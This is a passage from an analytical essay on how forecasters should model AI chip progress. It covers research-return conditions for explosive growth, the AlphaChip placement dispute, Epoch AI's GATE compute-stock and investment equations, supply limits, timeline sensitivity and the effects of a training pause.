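Growth after full automation then depends on how fast that limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r below 1 rules out an explosion in Trammell's model too, so the historical estimates are still useful as a first test. An r of 5 easily passes that test, but an explosion also requires the limit to rise fast enough.

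Trammell writes mainly about AI research, where he thinks automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with identical knowledge and share code and results without years of training. He expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. Chip research would benefit from the same jump, but it also involves long sequences of physical steps that adding researchers doesn't shorten.

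He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring when additional agents stop helping. A similar experiment on chips could use design problems that simulators can check, but it would reveal little about research on new materials or manufacturing equipment, where physical constraints are strongest.

### Physical limits

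No feedback loop can push price-performance beyond what physics allows. As chips approach that limit, r_H eventually falls below the level required for an explosion.

How much progress is possible before then depends on where the limit is. Cotra's forecast leaves room for about 21 doublings of price-performance from 2025. Suppose r_H falls by the same amount with each doubling, from 5 today to zero at the limit. If AI did all chip research, the hardware loop would pass the test on its own until price-performance had risen about 100,000-fold. In the earlier example, with 5% automation outside software and r_S at 0.8, the economy would stop passing the test after price-performance had risen about 1,500-fold. If only a hundredfold improvement remained, those gains would shrink to about 40-fold and 10-fold.

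Physics leaves plenty of room for chips to become more energy-efficient. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat, a bound called Landauer's limit. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or about 7 × 10^−13 joules per FLOP at its peak speed. Even if every FLOP erased a thousand bits, chips could become about 200,000 times more energy-efficient before reaching that bound. Chips built from ordinary transistors will fall well short of it because their wires and leakage currents also use energy.

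Energy efficiency is only one part of price-performance. Manufacturers can also make chips cheaper without making them more efficient, but then electricity becomes a larger share of the cost of using them, so further price cuts help less and less.

The more immediate worry is that current chip technology may be close to its limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that experts say so and lower their estimate of r for that reason, but they don't calculate the size of the reduction. Their judgement that r would stay comfortably above 1 is therefore one of the weaker steps in the argument. Someone who thinks a replacement technology is decades away could accept every historical estimate and still expect the loop to stall early. The counterargument, that AI systems might find a replacement much sooner than people would, is plausible but can't be checked against past data.

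### What AI does in chip design today

The best-known case of AI in chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which places a chip's large blocks, or macros, such as memory arrays and processor cores. This step, called macro placement, affects the chip's speed, size and power use, and there are far too many possible arrangements to try them all.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. It places the macros on a grid one at a time and, once all are placed, gets a score based on the estimated length of the wiring, how congested the wiring is and how densely the components are packed. Google's *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared the method with older placement programs and with layouts that a professional team had refined over several weeks. A 2021 paper in *Nature* reported that AlphaChip could produce layouts at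 least comparable to human ones in under six hours.

Other researchers have disputed this ever since. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps improvements and occasionally accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Researchers inside Google had already claimed in a 2022 study that a well-built version of simulated annealing beat the *Nature* method.

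Google researchers objected that the Cheng group, in an earlier version of its work, had not pre-trained AlphaChip on other chips, had given it too little computing power, had possibly stopped training too soon and had used older manufacturing technologies. In response, the group repeated the comparison using the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024. It also added designs for 7-nanometre technology, increased the number of data-gathering processes from 26 to 256 and doubled the length of training. Simulated annealing and human experts still produced better layouts than AlphaChip, with far less computing power.

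The new comparison is more convincing than the old one because it addresses Google's specific complaints and uses a commercial design tool to measure the finished layouts. But it used fewer data-gathering processes than Google's 512, which the Cheng group argues, citing Google's own documentation, only slows training. The group also says that nobody has yet confirmed AlphaChip's claimed benefits from pre-training or its performance on very large designs. As of November 2025, Google had not released all the code and data behind the *Nature* paper, which makes the original claims hard to check.

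Later research hasn't closed the gap for reinforcement learning in general. According to the Cheng group, most of the newer methods report results only on old contest designs, without measuring the finished chip's power, speed and area. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) says AlphaChip learns inefficiently from its trials and good placement depends on many things besides wire length, including power delivery. It favours learning a score from human experts' placements, which suggests that expert work is still the standard to match.

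Settling the dispute would do little to establish the automation share in chip research. Macro placement is one step in designing a chip, and design is only part of the research that improves price-performance. If placement made up 1% of that research, fully automating placement would add 0.05 to the explosion condition. Even that figure could be too high, because engineers have used placement software for decades and the historical estimate of r_H already includes gains from such tools. A specialised placement program also doesn't necessarily improve when the supply of general AI labour grows. The loop needs AI that takes over work people now do and gets more of it done as chips improve.

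There is more direct evidence of that for software research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% that August. This share only approximates f_S, because a company can count tasks in many ways and the automated ones may matter less than the rest. But a similar count from Nvidia, TSMC or ASML would be much better evidence about f_H than another placement contest.

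## Turning better chips into installed compute

A better chip design adds no computing capacity until factories have made the chips and somebody has installed them. It doesn't speed up chips already in data centres, whereas owners can usually load better software onto old chips as well as new ones. A model that values every installed chip at the latest price-performance will therefore show hardware progress too early.

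Epoch AI's *GATE* avoids this mistake by tracking price-performance and the compute stock separately. Other modellers can use the part of *GATE* that turns spending into compute without accepting the rest.

### The stock and what adds to it

*GATE* measures price-performance, H, as the FLOP that a dollar's worth of hardware can do in a year. If Q is the compute stock and I is the value of the chips installed each year at list price, then

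change in Q per year = I × H − 0.3 × Q

New chips add I × H, while failure and obsolescence remove 30% of the stock. Effective compute is Q × S, where S is algorithmic efficiency, and it changes by

g(S) × Q × S + I × H × S − 0.3 × Q × S

Growth in algorithmic efficiency, g(S), multiplies the whole stock, whereas H multiplies only new purchases. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, called this distinction critical and knew of no earlier work that made it. However, Davidson's earlier model had separated each year's new chips from the installed stock.

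The 30% rate is based mainly on data from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 graphics processors between 2012 and 2019. The processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, though some failed unusually early and the replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer. *GATE* also gives obsolescence as a reason for the high rate. But an obsolete chip computes as much as it did when new, and the equation already accounts for the better price-performance of new chips. Obsolescence should count only when owners switch old chips off, for example to free up electricity for better ones.

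### A doubling of price-performance, year by year

Suppose a company owns chips that can do 10^29 FLOP a year. It spends $30 billion a year on new chips at 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar, which adds 3 × 10^28 FLOP a year. This replaces the 30% of its stock that wears out each year, so the stock stays constant. Then price-performance suddenly doubles, and the company keeps spending $30 billion a year. Suppose also that new chips start to wear out in the year after purchase and that the extra purchases do not push up prices. The table gives the stock in units of 10^27 FLOP a year.

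| End of year | Chips bought before the doubling | Chips bought after it | Total stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| 2 | 49 | 102 | 151 |
| 3 | 34 | 131 | 166 |
| 4 | 24 | 152 | 176 |

The stock eventually doubles to 200, but it takes two years to get halfway there and still hasn't reached 200 after four. If algorithmic efficiency had doubled instead, effective compute would have doubled immediately.

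The wait is longer if chips last longer. If depreciation were 15% a year and purchases again started at the replacement level, the stock would reach only 148 after four years, because the company would be replacing fewer chips.

Better chips raise installed compute sooner when the stock is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year. If the company's stock of compute had been growing at that rate, and its spending stayed on the same path, a doubling of price-performance would put the stock 73% above its old path after one year and 93% after two. Most installed chips are recent during a boom, so a model that ignores the difference between new and old chips makes only a modest error, which grows when purchases level off.

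### The hardware equation and its defaults

*GATE* adds a ceiling to the usual research equation:

growth rate of H = θ × R^λ × H^(−β) × (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

Here R is yearly spending on hardware R&D, H_0 is the starting price-performance and H_max is the ceiling. *GATE* writes φ instead of β. The last factor starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude already used up, so growth slows from the start.

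The paper's appendix gives these default values and the ranges that users can choose from.

| Input | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting price-performance (FLOP a year per dollar) | 10^18 | 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Ceiling on price-performance (same unit) | 10^23 | 10^21 to 10^25 |
| Hardware R&D at the start | $100 billion a year | $10 billion to $1 trillion |
| λ, response to research spending | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 |
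| β, diminishing returns | 0.0769 | 0.01 to 1 |
| θ, scale factor | 0.192 | 0.001 to 1,000 |
| Chip spending at the start | $200 billion a year | $50 billion to $800 billion |
| χ, steepness of expansion costs | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| a, timescale of expansion | 2 years | 1 to 4 years |

The scale factor makes price-performance initially grow 27.5% a year. *GATE* derives the ceiling from energy use. It uses an estimate that ordinary transistors could eventually reach 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, assumes that electricity falls to a cent per kilowatt-hour, and spreads the cost over ten years. But that efficiency is for 4-bit numbers, while the starting value comes from the H100's 16-bit speed. *GATE*'s own 16-bit estimate, 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, would lower the ceiling to about 10^22 and allow a 10,000-fold improvement instead of a 100,000-fold one.

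With these defaults, a tenfold increase in R&D spending would add only about one extra doubling of price-performance over ten years. If spending stayed at $100 billion a year, price-performance would rise about 9.5-fold in that time. If spending jumped to $1 trillion a year at the start and stayed there, the gain would be about 18.5-fold.

This weak response comes partly from a questionable conversion. *GATE* starts with a λ of 0.4 for research labour, taken from computer chess, and divides it by Davidson's r of 5.2 to get a β of 0.0769. It then cuts λ to 0.14, on the grounds that extra money raises research labour less than proportionally. In dollar terms, this leaves r at 0.14/0.0769, or about 1.8. But Davidson had already measured research in dollars, so his estimate of 5.2 did not need this cut. Even before the ceiling has any effect, R&D spending has to grow about 15% a year to sustain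 27.5% growth in price-performance if r is 1.8, but only about 5% a year if r is 5.2.

A low λ is still reasonable for a sudden surge of money. A modeller could combine a slow short-run response with Davidson's long-run returns by keeping λ at 0.14, lowering β to about 0.027, and recalculating θ to match today's growth.

### The cost of expanding quickly

*GATE* represents the strain that rising worldwide orders put on the chip supply chain with an equation for total spending, E:

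E = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × I × H / Q)^χ − 1]

The expression I × H / Q is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock. When it is small, E is close to I and buyers pay list price. At the default values, the average cost rises steeply:

| Compute added per year, as a share of the stock | Average cost relative to list price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% (enough to replace lost capacity) | 2.3 times |
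| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

If the company in the earlier example represented the whole world, these costs would slow its growth further. If it again started with a budget just large enough to replace lost capacity, its stock would reach 146 after four years instead of 176.

The appendix's verbal example doesn't match the equation, so anyone rebuilding the model should work from the equation. With quadratic costs, a timescale of one year and spending equal to the value of the stock, expansion costs take up about 70% of the money in the example but 27% under the equation.

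Taken literally, *GATE*'s defaults imply very large expansion costs from the first year. *GATE* starts with 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI. If that is the whole stock, spending $200 billion on chips installs only about $13 billion worth at list price. Spending 100 times as much, $20 trillion, would add only about four times as much compute in the first year. The starting stock is deliberately low because *GATE* assumes that AI can use only about a tenth of the compute that exists. With ten times the stock, the $200 billion would install about $52 billion worth of chips.

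Recent data suggest that the equation overstates these costs. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, it puts the average cost at about 15 times list price, yet Epoch AI's own data show price-performance still rising 49% a year. List prices may already reflect some scarcity, because chip sellers can charge high margins when supply is short. AI chips were also a small part of the semiconductor industry when the boom began, so their makers could take capacity from other products. That will become harder as AI's share of production grows, so the equation may fit the next few years better than the last few.

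A deeper problem is that the equation bases cost on the amount of computation added, however the industry adds it. If new chips are twice as fast and factories make as many as before, computation doubles with no new factories, but the equation assigns the same cost as doubling the number of old chips. In practice, growth comes from both more chips and better ones. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled. Better chips account for the remaining 1.2-fold increase. A modeller could fix this by making expansion costs depend on the number of chips or on factory output.

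*GATE* also caps usable compute at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, based on how much heat the Earth can safely absorb from computers. This cap is so far above today's stock that it doesn't affect forecasts for the next several years.

### How the planner chooses investment

*GATE* models investment as the choices of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who controls the world economy and tries to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware R&D, software R&D and ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. The planner also splits compute between training AI and running it.

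The program that solves the model starts by guessing every yearly choice over about 160 years. It works out how much people could consume, then adjusts the choices and recalculates until it finds no further improvement. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute each task requires, so it can buy chips today because of work that AI will do many years from now.

The planner's choices depend on one another. Hardware R&D makes future chips better, so it is worth funding only if the planner expects to buy many of them. Software R&D is worth more when the planner has many chips to run the software on. The number of chips and their price-performance are therefore both endogenous, and they respond to the expected value of automation rather than to this year's sales.

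When Epoch AI released *GATE* in March 2025, it reported that spending on compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. With the default inputs, the planner immediately devotes about 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI called this unrealistic and attributed such results partly to the assumption that AI software can replace all human labour without robots or other equipment.

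Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, looked more closely at the investment result. They put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. They reason that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years could justify a huge investment.

They then tested two reasons why investors might spend less. Companies may capture only part of the value of their research, since competitors can copy it. Cutting the perceived returns to research by a factor of ten barely changed investment in 2025, probably because it left the incentive to buy chips mostly intact. Investors may also doubt that AI will ever do most work. When the planner also saw a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%.

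That is still about $16 trillion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, including buildings and other equipment as well as chips. To explain the gap, Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may fear regulation or taxes, expect physical work to be hard to automate, or be slow to believe in a radical change. They cannot say which explanation matters most. They take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see.

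The second possibility deserves more weight than they give it. The planner can redirect a fifth of the world economy in a year, whereas real companies have to raise the money. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, growth in spending depends on their reserves and on lenders and shareholders who may not share the planner's certainty.

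In his review, Golub notes that with complete markets, companies would make the same choices as the planner, except where they can't capture the benefits of research. To study real investment, he recommends adding taxes, subsidies and other distortions, which could lead companies to invest too little in research that others can copy, or too much in a race for a monopoly. He also questions whether more investment would be better for society, since companies ignore some of AI's risks as well as some of its benefits. He considers the assumptions about the costs of expanding hardware controversial and asks for a clearer economic justification.

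Epoch AI describes *GATE*'s results as conditional forecasts that are more useful for seeing how the parts of the system interact than for exact numbers. It also warns that the solver can fail for some inputs, and recommends changing an input slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. A reasonable way to model hardware is to keep the stock equation and replace the planner with observed or separately forecast spending.

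### What limits supply now

*GATE* represents a shortage of factories as a higher price, so the planner can always get more compute this year by paying more, which real buyers often can't do. The paper cites a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which found that the average time from the start of construction to production ranged from 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. Until new factories open, buyers are limited to existing plants, where they can bid capacity away from other products or pay for small improvements.

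Other parts of an AI chip may be scarcer than the processor. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and supplies it with data, and advanced packaging, which joins the parts together. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that chips can differ greatly in how much memory and packaging they need, so a forecast of the number of chips doesn't show which part will run short.

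Chips also need electricity. In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts at full power, not counting cooling and other equipment. By July, Epoch AI put AI's total draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. If each year capacity grows 2.6-fold and energy efficiency improves by 40%, power demand nearly doubles annually. A company that buys chips faster than it can get power connections will own chips it can't use.

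Despite these limits, Epoch AI estimates that installed AI compute has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It also estimates that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant, and buyers may just have been waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth of the total stock will settle near the same rate.

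Better price-performance explains less than half of that growth. Dividing 2.5 by the current 1.49-fold yearly improvement in price-performance leaves about 1.7-fold growth in spending, though the two estimates cover slightly different periods. A price-performance trend leaves out this spending and the time needed to build factories and power connections. It reflects a memory shortage only to the extent that the shortage raises chip prices. If memory makers ration supplies at a fixed price, fewer chips reach data centres but the trend doesn't change.

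Peak computing power can also be a poor guide to how much useful work the stock of chips can do. Peak computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, but Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold. Faster memory and better software could both explain part of the difference, so a modeller should check that the forecast of algorithmic efficiency doesn't already include the same gain.

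A modeller can keep a simple trend for price-performance and apply the supply limits to purchases. The compute added each year is then the smallest of what buyers can pay for, what factories and memory suppliers can produce, and what new power connections can support. Factory output would depend on construction started about two years earlier. Higher spending would still speed up growth, but a sudden increase would take years to have its full effect.

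## Measuring how far the choice moves a timeline

Adding research equations, AI labour or supply limits makes a hardware model harder to build and check, and it barely changes some forecasts. A modeller can usually tell in advance, with a little arithmetic, whether the extra work is worthwhile.

### Splitting the growth in training compute

Growth factors multiply, so comparing their contributions means comparing logarithms. Hardware's share of the growth in training compute is

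share = log(yearly growth in price-performance) / log(yearly growth in training compute)

Training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 through better hardware price-performance, bigger budgets and longer training runs. Hardware accounts for about a fifth of that growth if price-performance grows 1.37-fold a year, and about a quarter at Epoch AI's current estimate of 1.49-fold.

The one-quarter figure is approximate, because the price-performance estimate starts only in 2023 and both rates are uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold for training compute. The interval for price-performance is 1.36-fold to 1.66-fold. Combining the extremes of the two intervals gives a range of 17% to 37% for hardware's share.

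Hardware's share of the growth also measures how sensitive a forecast is to hardware progress. If that share is a quarter, raising hardware's logarithmic growth rate by 10% shortens the wait for any given amount of compute by about 2.5%.

### Waiting for a thousandfold increase

Suppose a forecaster thinks that some ability needs training runs 1,000 times larger than today's. The wait in years is

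log 1,000 / [log(yearly growth in spending) + log(yearly growth in price-performance)]

where spending includes the effect of longer runs. Now suppose hardware progress doubles its logarithmic rate, so that price-performance doubles every 10 months instead of every 20.

If spending keeps growing at its current rate, the wait falls from 4.3 years to 3.4, or to 3.6 with the lower estimate of 1.37-fold growth. So a very large acceleration in chip progress brings the date forward by only eight to ten months. Uncertainty about the current growth of training compute matters slightly more, since the wait is 5.0 years at 4-fold growth and 3.9 years at 6-fold.

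If spending stays flat, the same acceleration cuts the wait from about 17 years to 9, or from 22 years to 11 with the lower estimate. The table also shows two cases in between, which use the current estimate of 1.49-fold.

| Yearly growth in spending | Hardware's share of growth | Wait at today's hardware rate | Wait if that rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold, as now | 25% | 4.3 years | 3.4 years |
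| 1.7-fold | 44% | 7.5 years | 5.3 years |
| 1.2-fold | 69% | 11.9 years | 7.0 years |
| None | 100% | 17.3 years | 8.7 years |

The second row is a realistic possibility because it corresponds to the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of new AI chips. Training compute can outpace that growth for a while if developers train for longer and use a larger share of the world's chips, but eventually it can grow no faster than the chip supply.

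Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two further reasons to expect slower growth. When a project costs hundreds of billions of dollars and its returns are uncertain, investors will probably expand in steps, checking how well each new product sells before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to go from the first decision to a finished product.

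Hardware progress can matter even if spending keeps growing for a while. Suppose spending grows at the current rate for three years and then levels off. Bigger budgets multiply training compute by about 38, so better chips have to supply the remaining factor of 26. At today's rate of hardware progress, the whole wait is 8.2 years. Doubling that rate halves the wait to 4.1 years, even though budgets grow quickly for most of that time. A forecaster should therefore check whether spending would level off before the forecast reaches its target.

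These examples assume that chips start improving faster immediately, which increases hardware's effect on the timeline. If the faster rate began five years from now, it would come too late to affect a 4.3-year wait. With flat spending, it would cut the 17-year wait to about 11 years instead of 9.

### Why many models leave chip research out

Many recent models hold compute fixed or have it follow a preset path. Researchers use them to study whether AI that does AI research could greatly speed up progress within months or a few years through better software alone.

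In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) hold the compute stock roughly constant because developers can use better software much sooner than better chips. They estimate how fast software progress would accelerate if AI did all the software research. Past data on three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, though two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1.

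Averaging the estimates for the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

Software improves about 500-fold in those 17 months. At its current rate, hardware price-performance would improve about 1.8-fold, and many of the chips in use would still be older ones. Even if hardware progressed twice as fast, it would improve only about 3-fold. Holding compute fixed is therefore a reasonable simplification when software improves this quickly.

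But the 17-month figure depends on a λ above 1, and economists usually expect a lower value because of duplicated work. With λ at 0.5 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take almost four years. Chips designed after the start of the acceleration would then have time to reach data centres, so a modeller who doubts the high λ has more reason to include hardware.

### The software threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*

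Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, also hold compute fixed in their basic model. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in compute or human labour. Their condition is a product of three terms:

returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The third term is about 6.5, which means doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

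With these values, the condition holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. At 15%, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would roughly double research effort, which is just enough to offset diminishing returns.

They estimate the actual effect at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about half, but effort would need to double.

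The fourfold figure comes from the engineers' own judgement, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. But the 9% figure is an average over the whole period, and they believe recent points have been worth more than earlier ones.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. They cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But if research effort had grown fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would rise from 15% to about 22%. The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore weak evidence that software progress can't yet sustain its own acceleration.

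In another version of the model, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more compute and data. Output can mean a whole economy's production or one AI company's revenue. This makes the amount of compute endogenous, but only because buyers can afford more chips. The chips don't improve, since the model has no chip research, and the paper lists hardware research among its future extensions. This version therefore fits a company that reinvests its revenue in more chips well, but not a boom that leads to better chips.

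Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate whether this version passes the test. It needs five more measurements, including how much output rises when AI becomes more capable. They also expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop, which is one reason they calibrate the simpler model.

### Preset compute in the AI Futures Project's models

A model with a preset path for compute can include growth without modeling its cause. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year through December 2027 and that the leading company's share of it will grow 1.5-fold a year, so the company's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year. The rising share accounts for a third of that growth in logarithmic terms, but it can't keep rising at this rate for long because it can't exceed 100%.

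The AI Futures Project's newer model also takes the leading developer's compute and staff numbers from projections, which AI progress inside the simulation can't change. The model's date for superhuman coding is roughly five years later than in the group's earlier model, and slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of that delay.

Compute growth also matters after AI has automated AI research. Research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, plays a large role in the model. With median inputs, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In that case, more compute helps keep progress going. But in 38% of simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last.

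Lifland's adjustments to the model's output give a rough idea of how much the missing hardware feedback might matter. He raises the probability that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. That feedback is one of his main reasons, along with automation of the wider economy. He also expects AI developers to shift towards research that needs less compute. The larger adjustment for three years makes sense, since new chips would have more time to reach data centres.

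### Whether software progress needs growing compute

The case for leaving hardware out depends on algorithms being able to keep improving without more compute. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and some algorithms help only in large training runs. If software progress slows whenever compute growth slows, better chips contribute much more than the quarter share attributed to them.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model on this idea. They measure progress by AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, based on how long the task takes people. In their model, growth in compute drives algorithmic progress, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They also find a similar, roughly linear relationship between log training compute and log time horizon in two families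 of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. That supports one part of the theory, but it doesn't show what would happen to algorithm research if compute stopped growing. The model assumes that software progress can't sustain itself, so it isn't evidence against that possibility.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found algorithmic efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate how gains from better algorithms can depend on compute with an extreme model, in which capability equals compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller. If compute stays at 100 units, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing. If algorithm quality is already 200, doubling compute from 100 to 200 quadruples capability.

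They reply that researchers may have found algorithms for large runs because compute was growing and the rewards came from large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as many university laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change. Chan and colleagues add that researchers might learn to predict large runs from small experiments, run experiments with less compute, or find improvements that need fewer experiments.

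The reply is plausible, but AI research has had no long period of flat compute in which to test it. The dispute depends partly on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. If they do, Chan and colleagues report, the limited data available point against a software-only explosion. Trammell adds that a larger stock of chips lets researchers run more experiments at once, but a training run consists partly of steps that have to happen in order. Shortening those steps takes technical advances such as faster chips.

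The table shows how far the choice moves a forecast that requires 1,000 times more effective compute. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency currently triples each year. In the rows where algorithms depend on compute, the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to that of training compute.

| Spending | Algorithms | Wait at today's hardware rate | Wait if that rate doubles |
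|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as now | Improve regardless of compute | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| Grows as now | Depend on compute | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| Flat | Improve regardless of compute | 4.6 years | 3.6 years |
| Flat | Depend on compute | 10.3 years | 5.1 years |

If spending keeps growing as it does now, the wait is about the same whichever view of algorithms is right. If spending is flat, the wait under one view is more than twice as long as under the other, and the choice of view also determines whether faster chip progress saves one year or five. The last row exaggerates the effect if algorithmic progress responds only partly to compute, or responds after a delay. A modeller can represent the strength of that response as a number between zero and one and report how the date changes with it.

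### Choosing a treatment

Forecasters can easily put detail into the wrong part of a model. Of the four main parts of her forecast, Cotra spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies that as the part with the largest error. Before building a detailed hardware model, a forecaster should double and halve the hardware growth rate in a simple version and compare the effect on the result with the effects of varying other uncertain inputs. The following steps then help the forecaster choose how to treat hardware progress.

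1. **Set the horizon.** For a period of less than about two years, chips already in production and data centres under construction determine most of the compute supply. Fixed compute is adequate for asking what software could do alone, and a preset path is better for forecasting a date.

2. **Forecast spending.** If budgets keep growing about threefold a year until the forecast reaches its target, a fixed price-performance trend with an honest range is usually enough. If they level off earlier, hardware deserves much more attention. The forecaster should also decide how strongly algorithmic progress depends on compute.

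3. **Estimate how much chip research AI will do, and when.** In Davidson's simple equation, AI adds more to the growth of chip research than rising human investment does once it performs about a quarter of the tasks. This affects the forecast only if the resulting chips can reach data centres before the target date. AI that designs chips well in 2030 can't help a training run that starts in the same year.

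4. **Add only the links that could change the answer.** If budgets may level off but AI will do little chip research, a research equation driven by expected spending is enough. If AI may do much of that research well before the target date, the model also needs AI labour, diminishing returns and a delay before new chips arrive. A full economic model such as *GATE* is worth the trouble when the question is how AI, economic output and investment affect one another. For a date three years away, its many extra assumptions are likely to add more uncertainty than they remove.

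## Running a pause through each kind of model

A pause in AI training changes how many chips people buy, but on a fixed trend, price-performance depends only on the date, so it rises as it would have without the pause. If price-performance depends on research effort, it may rise more slowly, by an amount that depends on what the pause stops.

### What stops, where and for how long

Proposed pauses differ widely in what they restrict. The essay *We're not ready* supports a US ban on training runs larger than today's biggest, even if nothing slows chip production or algorithmic progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also limit further training of existing models, monitor smaller runs and restrict them to approved methods. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute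 Pause Button" that combines technical controls, tracking and regulation to block runs above a threshold. A stricter pause could halt all sales of AI chips.

In a hardware model, versions of a pause differ mainly in how many chip purchases they remove. A ban on frontier runs leaves demand from customers who use existing AI systems and from developers who train smaller ones. A ban on all large training removes more demand, and a ban on chip sales removes nearly all AI demand. A pause in only one country removes less than a global one because chipmakers can keep selling to developers elsewhere.

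Chip companies plan research years ahead, so their response to a pause also depends on how long they expect it to last and how much warning they get. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. With six years' notice, chipmakers might cut research long before the pause, or keep developing chips to sell when it ends. A modeller should therefore let research effort change when governments announce a pause, which may be well before training stops.

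### From halted training to chip research

A pause slows chip research only if developers who stop training buy fewer chips, chipmakers' expected revenue falls as a result, and chipmakers cut research in response. The effect can shrink at each step.

Suppose, for illustration, that frontier training accounts for 30% of spending on AI chips, and that AI chips bring in 60% of the revenue of the companies that do chip research. If nothing replaces the lost orders, revenue falls by 18%. Research spending also falls by 18% if companies keep it at a constant share of revenue, but by only about 7% if it responds to revenue as weakly as Nvidia's did in the recent boom. Companies have usually protected research in short slumps, so the larger cut is more plausible for a long pause than a short one.

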